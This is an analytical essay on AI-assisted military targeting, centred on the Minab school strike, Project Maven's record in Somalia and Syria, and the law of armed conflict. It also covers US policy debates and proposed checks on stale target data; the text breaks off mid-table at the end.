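The evidence that the building was a school existed in several places, and some of it was much easier to reach than the rest.

| Evidence | Where it was | Who could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and separate entrances, from 2015–16 | Satellite images | Anyone who opened a later image and looked at the building |
| Play area, from 2017 | Google Earth | Anyone with an internet connection |
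| The analyst's note, from 2019 | A tool with no link to the target database | Someone who knew to search that tool |
| Warnings that target information was out of date | The platform for developing targets | The staff and commanders who used it |
| Children in the building that morning | No known part of the target file | Someone watching the site, or anyone who knew it was a school |

An officer who saw only the target entry, however carefully they read it, could not have learned of the 2019 note because the two systems were not linked. The play area could be found without a secret source, but someone had to ask what the building was now used for. Someone reading a target file with an identity, coordinates and an image has little reason to ask that.

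Most accounts give old imagery as the cause. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the image used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the wall and the entrances appeared and about two years after the play area did. The image may therefore already have shown that the site had changed, but the published accounts do not establish whether its resolution and angle were good enough to tell. As with the old barracks entry in the earlier example, a newer image would have helped only if staff checked it for signs of a new use.

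CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike. According to The New Arab, the warnings were part of the platform on which staff developed targets and included an instruction to verify the information again.

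If this is right, the commanders knew the evidence was old, which is part of what comprehension requires, but they approved the strikes without verification. A clearer display or a better explanation of the software's reasoning would have made little difference to someone who had already decided to go ahead despite the warning.

Commanders have a partial defense if most entries carried a warning, because the warning could not then have shown them which site had become a school, and people tend to stop reading an alert that appears everywhere. Nobody has published how many entries carried one. Even if most did, checking them would have been feasible. If 600 of 1,000 targets had a warning and each took half an hour to check against a recent image, twenty people could have checked them all in 15 hours each. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the Israeli military says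 the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand. Commanders could have dropped the unchecked targets from the first day, or waited, unless surprise depended on that date and those targets.

It is uncertain whether anyone vetted the school as a target. The first section described vetting as one of two reviews in US doctrine, but The Decoder calls it optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether this review included vetting. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Three people who know the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale.

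How to prevent another such strike depends on whether staff vetted the entry. If they skipped vetting, a rule requiring it might have saved the school. If they did vet the entry, they missed a change that was visible on Google Earth, and the same vetting would presumably miss other changes.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. A command can't rebuild that expertise in the weeks before a war, but it can decide to attack fewer targets.

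### The unpublished investigation

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two answer basic questions, including whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages for Minab within a week, and that these pointed to US responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

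Because of this division, a record that stopped at whether the missiles hit and damaged their target would list the strike on the school as a success, since they hit the building they were aimed at. Only the wider review, or people on the ground, can reveal that the target itself was wrong. If a strike hits the wrong target in a less visible place, with no school and no journalists, the record may never be corrected.

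A general from outside Central Command ran a separate investigation and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then kept. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of missteps. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead together.

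According to the same sources, only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with people involved in the strike. Officers who were still approving strikes in Iran might have learned from them which entries to distrust. Reviewers often lack such feedback, and although it existed in this case, most of the people who needed it apparently could not see it.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon advisers intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand again called for its release (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have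 published it.

### Did reliance on AI contribute?

Early accounts gave reasons to doubt that AI was to blame. In March, a former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. The United States had spent decades preparing targets for a war with Iran, and the official would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. During the investigation, Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

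In September and October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. The September account drew on officials familiar with the investigation. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), it described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished report itself finds an overreliance on AI.

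These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database error predates the war and probably Maven itself, so AI did not create it. But The Washington Post also reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Software that uses database entries without checking them will pass on a wrong entry with a precise position and perhaps a high rank. An officer could easily mistake the precision of the coordinates for evidence about the building.

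"Overreliance" is also a vague word, and it could describe quite different mistakes.

| What may have happened | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Staff took the software's ranking as a sign that the entry was sound | Logs of how the school got onto the strike list |
| Staff assumed the software had checked the building's current use | The interviews with staff |
| Faster software led commanders to plan more strikes than people could vet | The number of people vetting and their time per target |
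| A language-model summary left out the age of the information | The text the model received and produced |

The first two would be automation bias in the usual sense. The third is a decision about workload, and it could happen even if every officer distrusted the software. Nothing published so far shows which the investigators meant, and there is no public evidence that a language model summarised the school's file.

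Knowing that Maven was involved doesn't help much either. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so almost any mistaken strike would have involved Maven, even if the software had no effect on mistakes. To estimate its effect, someone would need to compare strikes that staff planned with Maven to similar strikes they planned without it, or at least find out how many outdated entries staff caught before the war and how.

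It is also hard to say what would have happened without AI. A staff working by hand from the same database could have approved the same building. But it would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first morning, and the school might have come up later, after someone had looked at it again. The second possibility seems plausible, especially because commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings to supply targets quickly, but it remains a guess until the investigation is public.

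Nearly everything known about the investigation comes from unnamed officials, and different explanations suit different people. Blaming AI shifts some of the responsibility away from the commanders who bypassed the warnings, while blaming an old database protects a platform that the Pentagon has just made a permanent part of its budget. The bypassed warnings are harder to explain away than an AI error or an old database, because people chose to bypass them when they had the relevant information.

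### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more common. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept tried to approach that question by analyzing four years of strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, according to Katrina Manson's book. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

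The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

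Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 with a little over 30 out of 153. If every strike had the same risk of harm throughout, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance roughly one time in four.

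The rules for strikes also changed shortly before the software did. In 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened this requirement. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. The analysis lists all of these changes as other possible causes.

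Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that strikes surged in April 2017. Amnesty International counted 34 in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years together, and 47 in 2018. The monthly average was about 3.8 for those months of 2017 and 3.9 for 2018. On these numbers, the jump came about eight months before Maven arrived, and the pace barely changed in Maven's first year. Airwars' total of 153 strikes in the second period must then reflect either a further rise in 2019 or a broader count.

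It also means that the first 16 months of the "before" period fall under the old rules and the last eight under the new ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. Comparing the eight months just before Maven with the eight months just after would be a cleaner test, but each period has so few strikes that it might well find nothing.

The underlying data also has problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that another monitoring organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The change of collector falls in the middle of the "after" period, and a more thorough search for local reports would find more deaths even if nothing else had changed. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The new analysis counts at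 least 104 in four years, more than the lower figure for the whole campaign. The new analysis probably includes strikes that are harder to attribute to US forces, or records that Airwars has added since.

Official casualty figures can fall far short of reported harm. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, with at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded. Reports of harm can be false, as the command has argued, but an official count of two over hundreds of strikes is too small to support any comparison.

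The analysis correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the same data can't rule out that it did. If the looser rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike to 0.78, for example, then something else, possibly Maven, cut the toll by a third to the observed 0.52. The 0.78 figure is invented and there is no particular reason to believe it, but the observed totals would be the same if it were true. The Somalia data also does not support Palantir's statement to The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

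The obvious comparison, between strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules, is hard to make because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not know. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether a specific airstrike had relied on AI. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an article in The Independent, covers a strike from a period when a US official had publicly described using computer vision to find threats. The military later reported that it was "more likely than not" that two civilians had died.

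If the spokesperson's statement is literally true, the military does not keep the provenance records it would need to tell whether its software makes strikes better or worse. It also couldn't tell an officer whether an earlier mistake began with a model or a person. The statement may only mean that nobody had a convenient list, but even that would stop most people from checking.

### How accurate is Maven's image recognition?

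The 2024 Bloomberg report on the 18th Airborne Corps, the source of the earlier estimate of 80 targets an hour, put Maven's accuracy in recognising objects at about 60 percent and human analysts' at 84 percent. According to Manson's book, as Bot Mutiny relays it, the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent.

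These figures are out of date because the models have changed several times since, and no newer accuracy figures for Maven seem to be public. The lowest figures may also not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, so the training data included its terrain.

How such a figure affects a strike depends on how people use the software. If 60 and 84 percent are the shares of enemy vehicles that Maven and an analyst each find, and each misses vehicles independently of the other, an analyst who searches all the video and then adds Maven's detections will end up with about 94 of 100 vehicles. An analyst who looks only at what Maven has marked will end up with about 50, fewer than the 84 they would find alone. The second arrangement is cheaper and faster, so a headquarters is under pressure to choose it.

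None of these figures includes false alarms. They also have little to do with Minab, where a database entry was wrong and the missiles hit the building it listed. Even a perfect detector of trucks and launchers would not have detected a school unless someone had built it to look for one.

A case from Syria shows that a correct detection can still lead to a disputed strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle some 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men in the vehicle died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.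 The military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

The image recognition worked, because the model found a real vehicle that people had overlooked. The commander still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the men in it were a threat. The software's causal role is clearer here than in Minab or Somalia. If Manson's account is right, the observers had not seen the vehicle, and without Maven the men might well have driven past.

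## How much must the person who approves a strike understand?

The ground commander near Barisha had to judge a vehicle in the middle of a raid, while the planners who put the Minab school on a target list had far more time. The law of armed conflict gives both the same duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that they are not attacking civilians or a civilian object.

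The legal duty is to verify the target, and it does not explicitly require understanding the software. In the first section, one officer sent a second drone without knowing why the software had flagged the truck, while another knew the evidence was thin and approved the strike anyway. The first officer came closer to meeting the duty. Understanding matters in law mainly because it helps an officer recognise when there is reason for doubt.

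Under Article 52(3), attackers who are unsure whether something that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is in military use must presume that it is not. Article 50 contains a similar rule for people. Some doubt nearly always remains, and neither article sets a percentage, so lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption.

The presumption also works only if somebody is in doubt. A screen that shows "launcher" but omits "pipe", the second most likely label, removes the officer's reason to hesitate. At Minab, the file described the school as part of a naval base, so anyone who trusted it had no reason for doubt.

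### Which states have which duties

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Orenstein's legal analysis of the Minab strike, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), treats the duty to verify as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they joined the treaty. The treaty and customary rules differ mostly in the details.

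| Question | Parties to the Protocol | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must attackers verify the target? | Yes, under Article 57 | Yes, under customary law and its own targeting doctrine |
| What if they are in doubt about a school or house? | They must presume civilian use | Since 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has told commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military target |
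| Does an honest mistake break the law? | Lawyers disagree, but many ask what a reasonable commander would have believed | Not if the belief was reasonable and in good faith |

American doctrine is more specific than the treaty about target data. According to Orenstein, it requires the data to be current, and it requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting whatever label is already in a database.

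### What "feasible" means under time pressure

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as what is "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Other states use much the same wording. Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available before the attack, not with information that came out later.

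What is feasible therefore depends partly on the time available. If a truck carrying a suspected rocket will reach a launch site in two minutes, the officer doesn't have to spend ten minutes searching for old footage. If the truck is parked and the footage is in the same system, opening it is practicable, and an officer who doesn't open it has probably not done everything feasible. For a building that has been on a target list for years, the planners decide how much time there is.

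It is harder to say whether commanders may count pressure they created by choosing a fast pace of attack. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, and speed can have military value. Hitting many launchers in the first hour may prevent them from firing, which could also save civilians. A commander can reasonably argue that the law doesn't require giving up surprise to recheck every file.

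But if self-imposed pressure always counted as a reason to verify less, a headquarters could reduce its legal duty by doubling the number of targets or halving the number of reviewers, and the armed force with the fastest software would have the least to verify. Article 57 also covers the people who plan attacks, and Orenstein notes that its duty of "constant care" to spare civilians applies throughout planning, not only when someone approves a strike.

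The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, leans towards this second reading. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines its own observations with a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC warns that a faster tempo adds risk for civilians if it prevents people from considering information from different sources. It sees a legal and humanitarian need to preserve time for deliberation, and cites a US Army guide that recommends "tactical patience" to reduce civilian casualties.

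The best answer probably depends on who is being judged. The lone lawyer in the earlier time budget, who has 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets a day, can't create more time. The commander who set the number of targets can add lawyers, or postpone or drop some targets, and so has to justify the pace. That pace may be justified for mobile launchers but not for a warehouse that would still be there next week. No international court seems to have ruled directly on this question.

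### A recommendation with no visible sources

Suppose a system flags a building in a town as a weapons store. In trials, 97 percent of its flags were correct. The screen shows the location, the label and the 97 percent figure, but none of the reports or images the label is based on. An officer has half an hour to decide whether to approve a strike.

One view is that a commander may rely on a tested system in the same way as on an intelligence staff. Commanders have never read all the raw intelligence, and spy agencies routinely hide their sources even from the people who act on the information. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe broad agreement that the law allows people to use automated tools to inform their legal judgments, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).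 A precedent involving intelligence supplied by people also supports this view. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

On this view, the officer may approve the strike if the trials were sound. The system may well be more accurate than a tired analyst, but the officer can't question it in the same way. A commander who asks an intelligence officer "How do you know?" may learn that the claim comes from one informant who last visited in March. The officer can't get such an answer from the screen. Holland Michel points out that when one system merges many steps of analysis, the user can judge only whether to rely on the system. The Belgrade precedent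 also applies to less than it appears to, because the committee was considering whether to prosecute individuals, and an attack can breach the duty to verify without anyone being guilty of a crime.

Others hold that the officer must be able to question the basis of each recommendation. The ICRC comes close to this view. It wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" a system's outputs, and thinks an attacker who relies solely on one output to decide that something is a military target is unlikely to meet the legal duty. The officer in the example should therefore not approve the strike on the 97 percent alone.

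This is less strict than it sounds, because the ICRC also suggests checking the output against another source. A drone image of soldiers unloading crates might be enough, even if the system's own sources stayed hidden. But another source may not be available in time. If the building is supplying an attack that has already begun, the officer would then have to leave it alone or use older methods that may be less accurate. A system could also formally satisfy such a rule by including a button that displays the sources, even if nobody has time to use it.

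A third group would let officers rely on targeting software only within limits set by testing. Blanchard and Bruun describe how designers of autonomous weapons already restrict them to certain target types, areas and periods of operation. An armed force could restrict its targeting software in the same way, and the officer would then ask whether the trials covered buildings in a town like this one.

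The answer can change the decision, as it did for the launcher scores on a road with few launchers. If half of the buildings in the trials were weapons stores but only one in 50 are in this town, only about 40 percent of the flags would be correct, even if the system did as well on each kind of building as it did in the trials. Testers can work out such limits before a war, and an officer can apply them in a minute. But the ICRC warns that machine learning can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that enemies will deliberately behave in ways the training data did not contain. Even within the limits, about 30 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong, and the officer could not tell which.

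What Article 57 requires depends on what is feasible, so it does not fully fit any of these views. If half an hour is enough to get a drone over the building, approving the strike without sending one falls short of the duty, however accurate the system was in trials. If no further check is possible, the system's accuracy in comparable conditions may be the best evidence of how much doubt remains. A commander who wants to rely on that evidence needs to know what the trials covered, which is not a lot to understand but is more than a percentage alone conveys.

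### Was the Minab strike unlawful?

American officials have called the Minab strike a mistake. According to Lawfare, several of them, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school or civilians. Those statements address only part of the legal question. Orenstein considers separately whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible.

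On the first point, Orenstein finds the strike unlawful on its face, because the building was a school. The American good-faith rule could excuse the error only if it was reasonable to believe the building was a military site. Failing to check the building's current use would be a separate breach of Article 57. The school was a fixed site, unclassified satellite images showed that it had changed, and he finds the use of such old data "difficult to reconcile" with a duty to do everything feasible. This seems right, because few targets are easier to recheck than a building.

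A war crime requires more. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, refers to "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects". In March, when nobody in the chain of command appeared to have known that the building was a school, Orenstein thought a mistake based on stale data fell well short of this standard. He also thought commanders were unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them that the classification was wrong.

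The bypassed warnings that CNN reported in July greatly strengthen the case for negligence. They add less to the case for intent, because nothing published suggests that the warnings identified this building as a school.

The UN fact-finding mission went further in September and concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in its strikes. The two assessments may differ partly because they used different legal standards. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats an attack as wilful if the attacker was reckless, meaning they accepted a known risk, while the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Officers who approved a list after reading that its entries might be wrong are closer to recklessness than officers who never saw a warning. A trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

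Orenstein considers American military law a more realistic route. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict a service member for neglecting a duty they knew about or should have known about, without proof that they meant to hit a school. But the article covers only uniformed personnel, not civilian analysts or software contractors. Prosecutors would also have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is hard when it isn't clear which agency was responsible for the entry.

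Whether AI contributed matters little to the breach of Article 57, because the planners had to verify the target whichever tool supplied it, but it matters more for preventing the next mistake. Orenstein suggests that software that took in old target codes without checking them may have "laundered" the error by making it look like fresh analysis. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites an internal US finding that human error, not the technology, was to blame, and objects that the two are hard to separate when software shapes what people see. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify and entrench existing failures.

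Orenstein also says the law requires an independent, public investigation. The rules he cites clearly require states to investigate credible allegations of war crimes and to prosecute where appropriate, but it is less clear that they require anyone to publish the result. The Pentagon can therefore withhold its report and still claim to have met its duty to investigate.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it sets rules for testing and senior review. Because it covers weapons, it barely applies to Maven, which proposes targets but leaves the order to a person.

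The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons depends on the person taking an active part. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Under the directive, a system whose users spend 20 seconds on each target would still count as decision support. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is is a critical gap, and that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

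President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress feared the revision would weaken the safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the aircraft identification studies, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law.

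A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. The directive is looser than the official suggested, since it does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The statement about responsibility is legally correct, but it does not specify what the responsible person must know before approving a strike.

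### Congress and the September 2026 hearing

Congress has acted mostly through the annual defence bill. In June, the advocacy group ARI told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By July, the Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

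The Senate text would go further than the directive in one respect. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Maven is used to plan attacks. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. However, the bill does not describe what that judgment would involve, so a half-hour review and a 20-second glance could both qualify, depending on who decides what is appropriate.

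On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that does not write laws, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software, so the hearing did not include the people who could have said how long reviews take.

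In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Another article on Just Security criticises the assumption behind many proposed rules that human control is a meaningful safeguard in itself, citing automation bias and the loss of skills among people who rely on software. The final defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still before Congress in early December, so the Senate's wording was not yet law.

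### International declarations and talks

The international text closest to the problem is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding, and it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its signatories say that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. An officer with this general knowledge of a system could still be unaware that two reports on a truck came from the same video.

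The ICRC goes further, asking that users have the ability and time to challenge particular outputs. It also argues that states should legally review decision-support software that is built into weapons or influences how they are used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews for new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far this requirement extends to software that only informs a decision. If it doesn't cover such software, an armed force could introduce a new program for choosing a missile's targets without a legal review, even though a new missile would need one.

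Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether decision-support systems need separate international talks, apply lessons from the debate on autonomous weapons, and fund research on what is still unknown. Adding the subject to the existing talks on autonomous weapons would save money and use a decade of expertise, but those talks deal with weapons that act without human intervention. Negotiators would have to either cover only the few decision-support systems that resemble such weapons or take on a subject too broad to treat in detail.

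A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2016 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text, which leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), American and Russian opposition also kept the conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

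Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the officer with the truck or the planners of the Minab strike, because people made those decisions. In June 2026, states held separate, informal UN exchanges that are more relevant to these cases because they covered military AI in general. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those meetings, starts with the use of AI in deciding whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

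## What would make checking possible at this speed?

US Central Command changed how it checks its targets while states were still discussing rules for military AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven Smart System after the Minab strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

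Comparing satellite photos over time addresses the failure that mattered most at Minab, where the file on a building was wrong about its use. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Software can make that comparison for every building on a list, so people can focus on the buildings that have changed.

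However, Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. If it flags a listed barracks as a probable school, the database will keep listing it as a barracks until someone at the responsible agency changes the entry. A planner who gets the entry through another system may never see the flag, much as the commanders never saw the analyst's note from 2019. Freezing a flagged entry in the database until its owner responds would solve this, but the published accounts mention no such rule. They also don't give the number of targets the new checks have flagged, so it is too early to say how well the checks work.

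### A second machine check

Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A second program that catches 80 percent of the errors leaves 10. If the second program shares the first one's data and catches only 20 percent, it leaves 40.

The data matters more here than the model. Two models from rival companies will both label the Minab building a barracks if they use the same database entry, while a much simpler program that compares satellite images from 2013 and 2026 could detect the new wall. The open-source intelligence is therefore probably the more valuable of Central Command's additions. A search for inconsistencies can find contradictions in a file, but it will miss errors in a file that is consistent.

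Open sources can be wrong or incomplete. An enemy could label a weapons depot as a school on a public map, so a flag should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target. A village school may not appear online at all, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a site is not a school.

A second check takes little human time even if it raises many false alarms. If the better program also flags 10 percent of the 950 correct targets, people have to examine 95 false alarms and 40 real errors. At half an hour each, this takes about 68 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 targets.

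The larger risk is that reviewers look less carefully at a target once it has passed the machine check. In the table, people are assumed to resolve every flag correctly and then review the remaining targets. They normally catch half of the errors that are left, but only a fifth if they trust the machine check too much.

| Second check | Errors left by the machine | Errors left if reviewers stay alert | Errors left if reviewers relax |
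|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | Does not apply |
| Separate data, catches 80% | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Shared data, catches 20% | 40 | 20 | 32 |

With the weak check and relaxed reviewers, 32 errors get through, compared with 25 when there is no second check. A headquarters therefore needs to know how many errors its checker catches before telling anyone that a target has "passed".

### Age limits that block a strike

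Before the Minab strike, commanders bypassed warnings that target information was out of date. An age limit would instead stop the software from sending a target with outdated information for approval until somebody had confirmed the target's current use.

The limit has to apply to the date when analysts last confirmed how the building was used. The school's coordinates were correct, so checking them would have found nothing wrong. A useful file would show that analysts confirmed the location this week but last confirmed the building's use in 2013. It could also show that the two reports on the truck came from the same source, which would expose the double counting. Experiments on displays of this kind had mixed results, but a block doesn't depend on a busy officer noticing a date.

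The right limit depends on how quickly the facts change. If 5 percent of listed buildings change use each year, as in the earlier barracks example, a one-year limit means at most about 5 percent have changed since the last check. A 90-day limit reduces this to just over 1 percent. For a truck, the limit would have to be minutes.

Keeping a target list current in peacetime would take few people. Assuming half an hour per check, rechecking 1,000 buildings every 90 days would take 500 hours, about the work of one full-time analyst. A list of 13,000 would need about 13 analysts, plus new satellite images. Difficult sites would take longer, but the cost still seems small compared with the cost of a campaign that fires Tomahawks at the listed buildings.

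People can get around a block too. An analyst in a hurry might attach a new image without studying it, which would reset the date and make the file look better. It would help to require a named analyst to record the building's current use and the evidence for it. Commanders will also want an override for emergencies. If a senior officer has to sign each override, the command can at least count them, and would notice if it had overridden the limit for half of its list.

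### When delay loses the target

Any block adds delay. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College explain why that delay worries the military. They expect a war against a major army to involve thousands of targets a day. Many would be vehicles that had probably moved since staff planned the attack one to four days earlier. If people had to recheck every detection, targets would queue, and a launcher could flee or fire while its detection waited to be checked.

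This objection is strong for mobile targets. Suppose software flags 100 trucks, half of them launchers. Striking immediately would hit all 50 launchers and all 50 ordinary trucks. A ten-minute check would spare 40 of the ordinary trucks but let 15 launchers escape. If families use the road, most people would choose the check. A commander whose troops are within range of those 15 launchers might not, and the launchers that escape may also kill civilians.

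The same numbers give a very different result for buildings, because almost all of them will still be there after the check. A commander who waits may still lose surprise, or the people and equipment inside may leave, but that is a reason to check the building before the war starts, when there is time.

| Target | Time available | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
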